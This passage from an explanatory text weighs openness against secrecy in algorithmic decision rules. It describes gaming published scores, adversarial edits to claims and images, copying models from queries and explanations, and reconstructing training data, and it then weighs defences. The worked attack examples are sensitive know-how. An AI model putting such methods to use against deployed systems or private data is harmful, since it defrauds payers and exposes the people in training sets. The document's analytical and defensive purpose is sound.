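In Colombia, the inputs were reasonable signs of poverty, but officials falsified the answers on the forms, which no choice of questions could have prevented. The whole system was badly designed, because municipalities collected and processed the data with too little checking and their politicians gained from low scores. Rudin's ideal also doesn't suit a poverty score. A lender may want borrowers to do whatever improves their credit score, but a government doesn't want a family to take a child out of school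 to qualify for health insurance.

The Kenyan formulas fail Rudin's test, since making more calls does not raise anyone's income. She would presumably tell the lender to choose better inputs, but those may not exist for someone with no credit history. Björkegren and colleagues found that some of the most predictive inputs, such as the phone's average battery level, were also among the easiest to change. In their simulations, removing such inputs sometimes made predictions worse, while the robust method could keep them with smaller weights. In the experiment, good design reduced the damage from disclosure but did not eliminate it.

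### Who can game a rule and who learns it anyway

Everyone can see what a published rule rewards, but some people can adapt to it more easily than others. In Kenya, participants who described their technical skills as advanced could change their behaviour about 9 percent more easily than other participants. Differences between individuals were much larger, with someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finding it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. A published rule favours the wrong applicants if the people who game it most easily are not the ones who most deserve the benefit.

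A secret rule favours people with connections, time or inside access. The officials who altered Colombia's scores worked inside the system, so the formula would have been hardest to keep from them. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who studied an African phone lender for several months. He used 30 SIM cards to generate data, worked out the lender's hidden rule, stole $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Volunteers in Germany worked more openly, pooling people's data to try to reconstruct SCHUFA's secret credit formula.

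Honest applicants with few contacts are likely to do worst when the rule is hidden. Ghalme and colleagues used the social network on Prosper to simulate what borrowers could learn from people they knew. One borrower would have got a loan with her original details, but she changed them because nearly everyone she knew had been refused, and the lender turned her down. When applicants had little information, the hidden rule refused roughly half of the creditworthy people whom the published rule would have approved. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related research in which people see only the results of others like themselves. A hidden rule can then treat two groups unequally because one has more past decisions to learn from.

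An organisation can instead publish its rule and keep secret whose information it will check. If a welfare office checks one case in 20 at random, and a check always detects a false answer, a person who lies loses on average when the penalty is more than 20 times the gain. Visits to a few homes would probably have exposed the Colombian municipality where 45,000 people had the same score. Anagnostides and colleagues suggest random audits for heart transplants too, with a penalty when a review board finds no medical reason for a device. They warn that badly designed audits could have unintended consequences. One danger is that doctors who fear a penalty will withhold a device from a patient who needs it.

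## What disclosure gives an attacker

If an insurer publishes its rules for paying medical claims, patients can find out why it refused to pay, and a dishonest clinic can work out what to write on its next claim. An attacker may alter the record a model reads, copy the model, or use it to find out whose data is in its training set. Disclosure can make all three easier, but keeping a model secret or making it complicated does not prevent them.

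### Altering an input

American insurers pay clinics according to codes for each diagnosis and treatment, and the clinics enter the codes themselves. Suppose an insurer screens claims with a rule list that has four yes-or-no inputs:

1. If the clinic marked the claim as an emergency, pay it.
2. Otherwise, if nobody approved the treatment in advance, send the claim to a reviewer.
3. Otherwise, if the bill is over $5,000, send it to a reviewer.
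4. Otherwise, if the diagnosis does not match the treatment, send it to a reviewer.
5. Otherwise, pay it.

A clinic that has read the list can get any claim paid by marking it as an emergency. If 300 of 1,000 claims should go to a reviewer, marking those 300 as emergencies gets them all past the model.

An attacker who knows the first rule in a rule list can get that rule's answer for any record by making the record meet the rule's conditions, and a short rule has only one or a few. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that short rule lists usually have this weakness. A list can avoid it only if nearly all the records have the same correct answer.

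The researchers also tested small decision trees trained on the COMPAS records from Broward County. They attacked each tree separately, changing at most one yes-or-no input per defendant to make the prediction wrong. Every tree lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy. Good models predict about two-thirds of these cases correctly, so after the attack the trees would have been correct for fewer than one defendant in ten. On two sets of credit records, only one tree withstood the attack.

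This is a worst case, because the attacker knew the tree and could change any input in either direction. A defendant would only want to look less risky, and can't edit court records or a date of birth. Changing the answer to an input such as "more than three prior offences" also counts as one change, whether the true number is 4 or 14. The result is more relevant to medical billing than to bail decisions, because clinics write their own claims.

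### Why black boxes are not safe either

Hsu and colleagues did not test whether large black-box models would have resisted the same attack on these records, but they cite theoretical work in which wider, more complex networks tended to be more vulnerable. An attacker who cannot see a model can train a substitute on similar data, find input changes that cause errors in the substitute, and try them on the real model. These changes often cause errors in both because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar patterns.

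An attack designed to fool one model can also fool similar ones. Hsu and colleagues tested this with ten models that recognise animals in photographs and were right 97 percent of the time on unaltered images. When the researchers slightly altered the photographs to fool one model, its accuracy fell to 44 percent on average, and the accuracy of the other nine fell to 62 percent. Those nine lost about 35 points to an attack aimed at a different model, though the researchers describe this as poor transfer. All ten shared most of their layers, which probably made the attack carry over more easily.

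Models that read medical images have the same weakness. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues showed in a 2019 article in *Science* that adding noise too faint for a person to see could make a model classify a harmless mole as cancer. They pointed to billing as a motive. If an insurer pays for surgery only when its model finds cancer, a clinic could profit from altering the image, and a human reviewer would see nothing wrong.

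### Switching to another model

An organisation under attack can switch to a different model that is about as accurate, and it may have many to choose from. With the tolerance Hsu and colleagues chose, the Rashomon set (all the models within a small margin of the best) contained about 850,000 small trees for the Broward County records. The organisation can calculate this set in advance, so it does not have to train a new model during the attack.

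The replacement must make different decisions from the old model, or the attack will work on it too. On the altered records, the difference between two models' error rates cannot exceed the share of records on which they disagree:

|error of new model − error of old model| ≤ share of altered records on which they disagree

Suppose an attack alters records so that the old model gets 7 percent of them right. A replacement that gets 60 percent of them right must disagree with the old model on at least 53 percent. The two models could still agree on most unaltered records.

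The researchers attacked the best tree for each of six data sets and ran the other trees on the altered records. Trees whose ordinary predictions differed more from the best tree's generally did better, although the link was weaker on two data sets. An attacker might instead look for changes that fool several trees at once. When Hsu and colleagues tried this on up to ten trees, the attack did less damage to each tree as the number of trees grew. They used only 100 records from each data set and a very slow search, so a better method might do more damage.

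Switching also depends on someone noticing the attack. A clinic that alters one claim in fifty may never give the insurer a reason to switch.

### Copying a model

Someone who can query a hidden model can often reconstruct it, as with the hidden version of CURB65 described earlier. A linear score takes very few queries. Suppose a lender's website uses a secret logistic regression with two yes-or-no inputs and shows each applicant's risk of default. Three invented applicants are enough to copy it:

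| Invented applicant | Risk shown | Log odds | What the copier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, no new job | 27% | −1.0 | The starting score is −1.0 |
| Missed payment only | 38% | −0.5 | A missed payment adds 0.5 |
| New job only | 33% | −0.7 | A new job adds 0.3 |

A score with d inputs has d weights and a starting score, so d + 1 answers usually reveal all of it, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explained in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They used 1,485 queries over two and a half minutes to copy a model of people's incomes that they had set up on Amazon's service. That many queries would have cost less than a dollar at the minimum price Google then set for its own service. Showing only the decision, without its probability, slowed the copying by up to 100 times for some models, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99 percent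 of possible inputs.

Explanations let an attacker copy a model with fewer queries. A common type, the gradient, lists how much the output would change if each input rose slightly. For a linear score, that list is the weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, pointed out that one explanation and one ordinary answer are therefore enough to copy a linear score with 784 inputs, which would otherwise take 784 answers. A copy of a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 explanations, compared with 1,000 ordinary answers. For larger networks, explanations reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

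Those two papers are now dated, and their models were small by current standards. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies, reports that newer methods can recover some decision trees exactly from counterfactual explanations. The refused borrower described earlier shows why. She had held her job for 10 months and was told that two more would have got her the loan. That reveals a threshold of 12 months, and a rival with enough such letters could work out the rest of the model.

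Copying a model harms a company that sells its predictions, and it gives an attacker a private version on which to practise altering inputs. An agency that has published its rule list has no secret model left to copy, but an attacker can use the published rules for the same practice.

### Revealing the training data

A model can also expose private information about the people whose records it was trained on. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a man's record was in the training data learns that he has HIV. Researchers call this kind of attack membership inference. A more ambitious attacker may try to reconstruct the records themselves.

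A single short model leaks little because it can hold little information about anyone. Hsu and colleagues prove that the most a decision tree can leak grows roughly in proportion to its number of endpoints. Their version of the Broward County data has 15 yes-or-no inputs for each of 7,207 people, or about 108,000 entries. A list of four rules that each test one input can take about 26 million forms, so learning which form the program chose gives an attacker at most about as much information as 25 yes-or-no answers. This limit applies to the data as a whole, so a rule that fits only one unusual person could still expose her.

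How much a model leaks about its training data also depends on how the developer builds it. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2023) found that, at the same accuracy, decision trees and rule lists from an exhaustive search leaked less than those built one step at a time.

Large models can hold more information about their training data. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) reconstructed most or all of the training data from random forests, using only information that common software stores with the model. A standard protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no one person's record has much effect on the result. But in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025) found that the only forests that fully resisted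 their attack predicted no better than a model that gives everyone the same answer.

Explanations can reveal whether a record was in the training data, even when the model stays hidden. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) provides early evidence. A network is often more confident about records it was trained on, so small changes to those records affect its output less and the numbers in a gradient explanation are smaller. An attacker can therefore guess that records with small numbers were in the training data. This worked on records of Texas hospital stays with 6,170 inputs, where the network was right about 98 percent of its training records but only 52 percent of new ones. It did no better than chance on diabetic patients' records with 127 inputs, where the network had memorised much less. LIME explanations did not reveal membership either. Explanations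 that show the user the training records with the most influence on the prediction were the most dangerous. Members of minorities were especially at risk, because unusual records tend to have more influence.

Explanations can also reveal the data of the person they describe. In the invented loan refusal, SHAP gave the applicant −6 points for income. Anyone who knows that the typical applicant earns €38,000 and that each €1,000 of income changes the score by one point can work out that she earns €32,000. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend protecting explanation reports as sensitive data.

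### Releasing many good models

Short models that each leak little can leak much more together. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 people's records from each data set, released up to 200 trees one after another, and used the attack by Ferry and colleagues to reconstruct the records. The reconstructions improved as they released more trees, and improved faster when the trees made very different predictions. These differences also allow a replacement model to survive an attack.

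To decide how many trees an owner could safely release, the researchers set a limit on how far the reconstruction error could fall, at 35 percent below a baseline for each data set. They also looked for the point at which adding trees stopped making the group much harder to attack:

| Data set | Most trees within the privacy limit | Trees after which protection levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Broward County (COMPAS) | 2 | 7 |
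| FICO home equity credit | 6 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 120 | 12 |

An owner who released enough trees for good protection would exceed the 35 percent privacy limit on the Broward County data but stay well under it on the diabetes data. That limit is only an illustration, and a stricter one would allow fewer trees. Trees kept in reserve leak no information, but each time the owner switches trees, an attacker gains access to another one.

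One person is harder to pick out in a larger dataset. Changing one record in 7,207 changes any model's error rate by at most 1/7,207, so the gap between that model's error rate and the best model's changes by at most 2/7,207. The Rashomon set is therefore almost the same with or without a given person, and releasing it reveals much more about the group than about that person.

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that researchers exaggerate the danger of membership inference in general. An attack that Oksuz and colleagues describe used explanations to identify about 3 percent of the training photographs while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the others. If 1,000 of 10,000 candidates were in the training data, it would flag 30 correctly and 9 wrongly, so 77 percent of its flags would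 be correct. Jebreel and colleagues require 95 percent before they call an attack reliable, and they warn that strong defences can reduce a model's accuracy for little benefit. Their standard suits someone who needs proof, but an employer who wanted to avoid hiring people with HIV might act on 77 percent.

### Defences and what they cost in openness

An owner can give different people different levels of access, an approach often called staged access. A welfare office, for example, could arrange it like this:

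- The public sees what the model is for, which inputs it uses and how often it is wrong about each group.
- A person affected sees her own data and the reasons for her decision.
- An auditor sees the whole model, the alternatives and the training data, under supervision and without taking copies away.

Hsu and colleagues similarly suggest keeping a varied set of models inside the organisation and disclosing only a few, but everyone else then has to trust the auditor. The judges in the SyRI case had no independent check to trust, and Glenn Rodríguez would have needed an auditor willing to recalculate one prisoner's score. Disclosing a single short model leaks little information, so preventing that leak is a weak reason to make people depend on an auditor.

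Query limits slow copying, but an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, and Oksuz and colleagues note that copying from counterfactuals may take so few queries that it looks like ordinary use. The limits also block honest outsiders. The journalists who tested Rotterdam's model had to score thousands of altered records, which software that counts queries would flag as an attack. Owners can instead make the explanations slightly less accurate. The methods in *DeepLeak* (2026) cut membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 percent and reduced the explanations' usefulness by at most 3.3 percent on average.

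Checking inputs at their source is the best protection against altered records, and it lets the owner publish the model. An insurer could compare the word "emergency" on a claim with the ambulance record, and a lender could get an applicant's income from the tax office. The applicant gives up some privacy, because the check links records that different bodies used to hold separately. The source can also be wrong, as when the South African government counted people's bank deposits as income. Applicants therefore need to see the source's records about them and have a way to correct errors.

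When a lender rotates its models, what attackers and honest applicants know about them goes out of date. An honest applicant then can't check in advance how the lender will judge her, and afterwards she needs to know which model it used. Two equally accurate models can give different results for her, so if the lender refuses her, she could fairly ask why it used that model.
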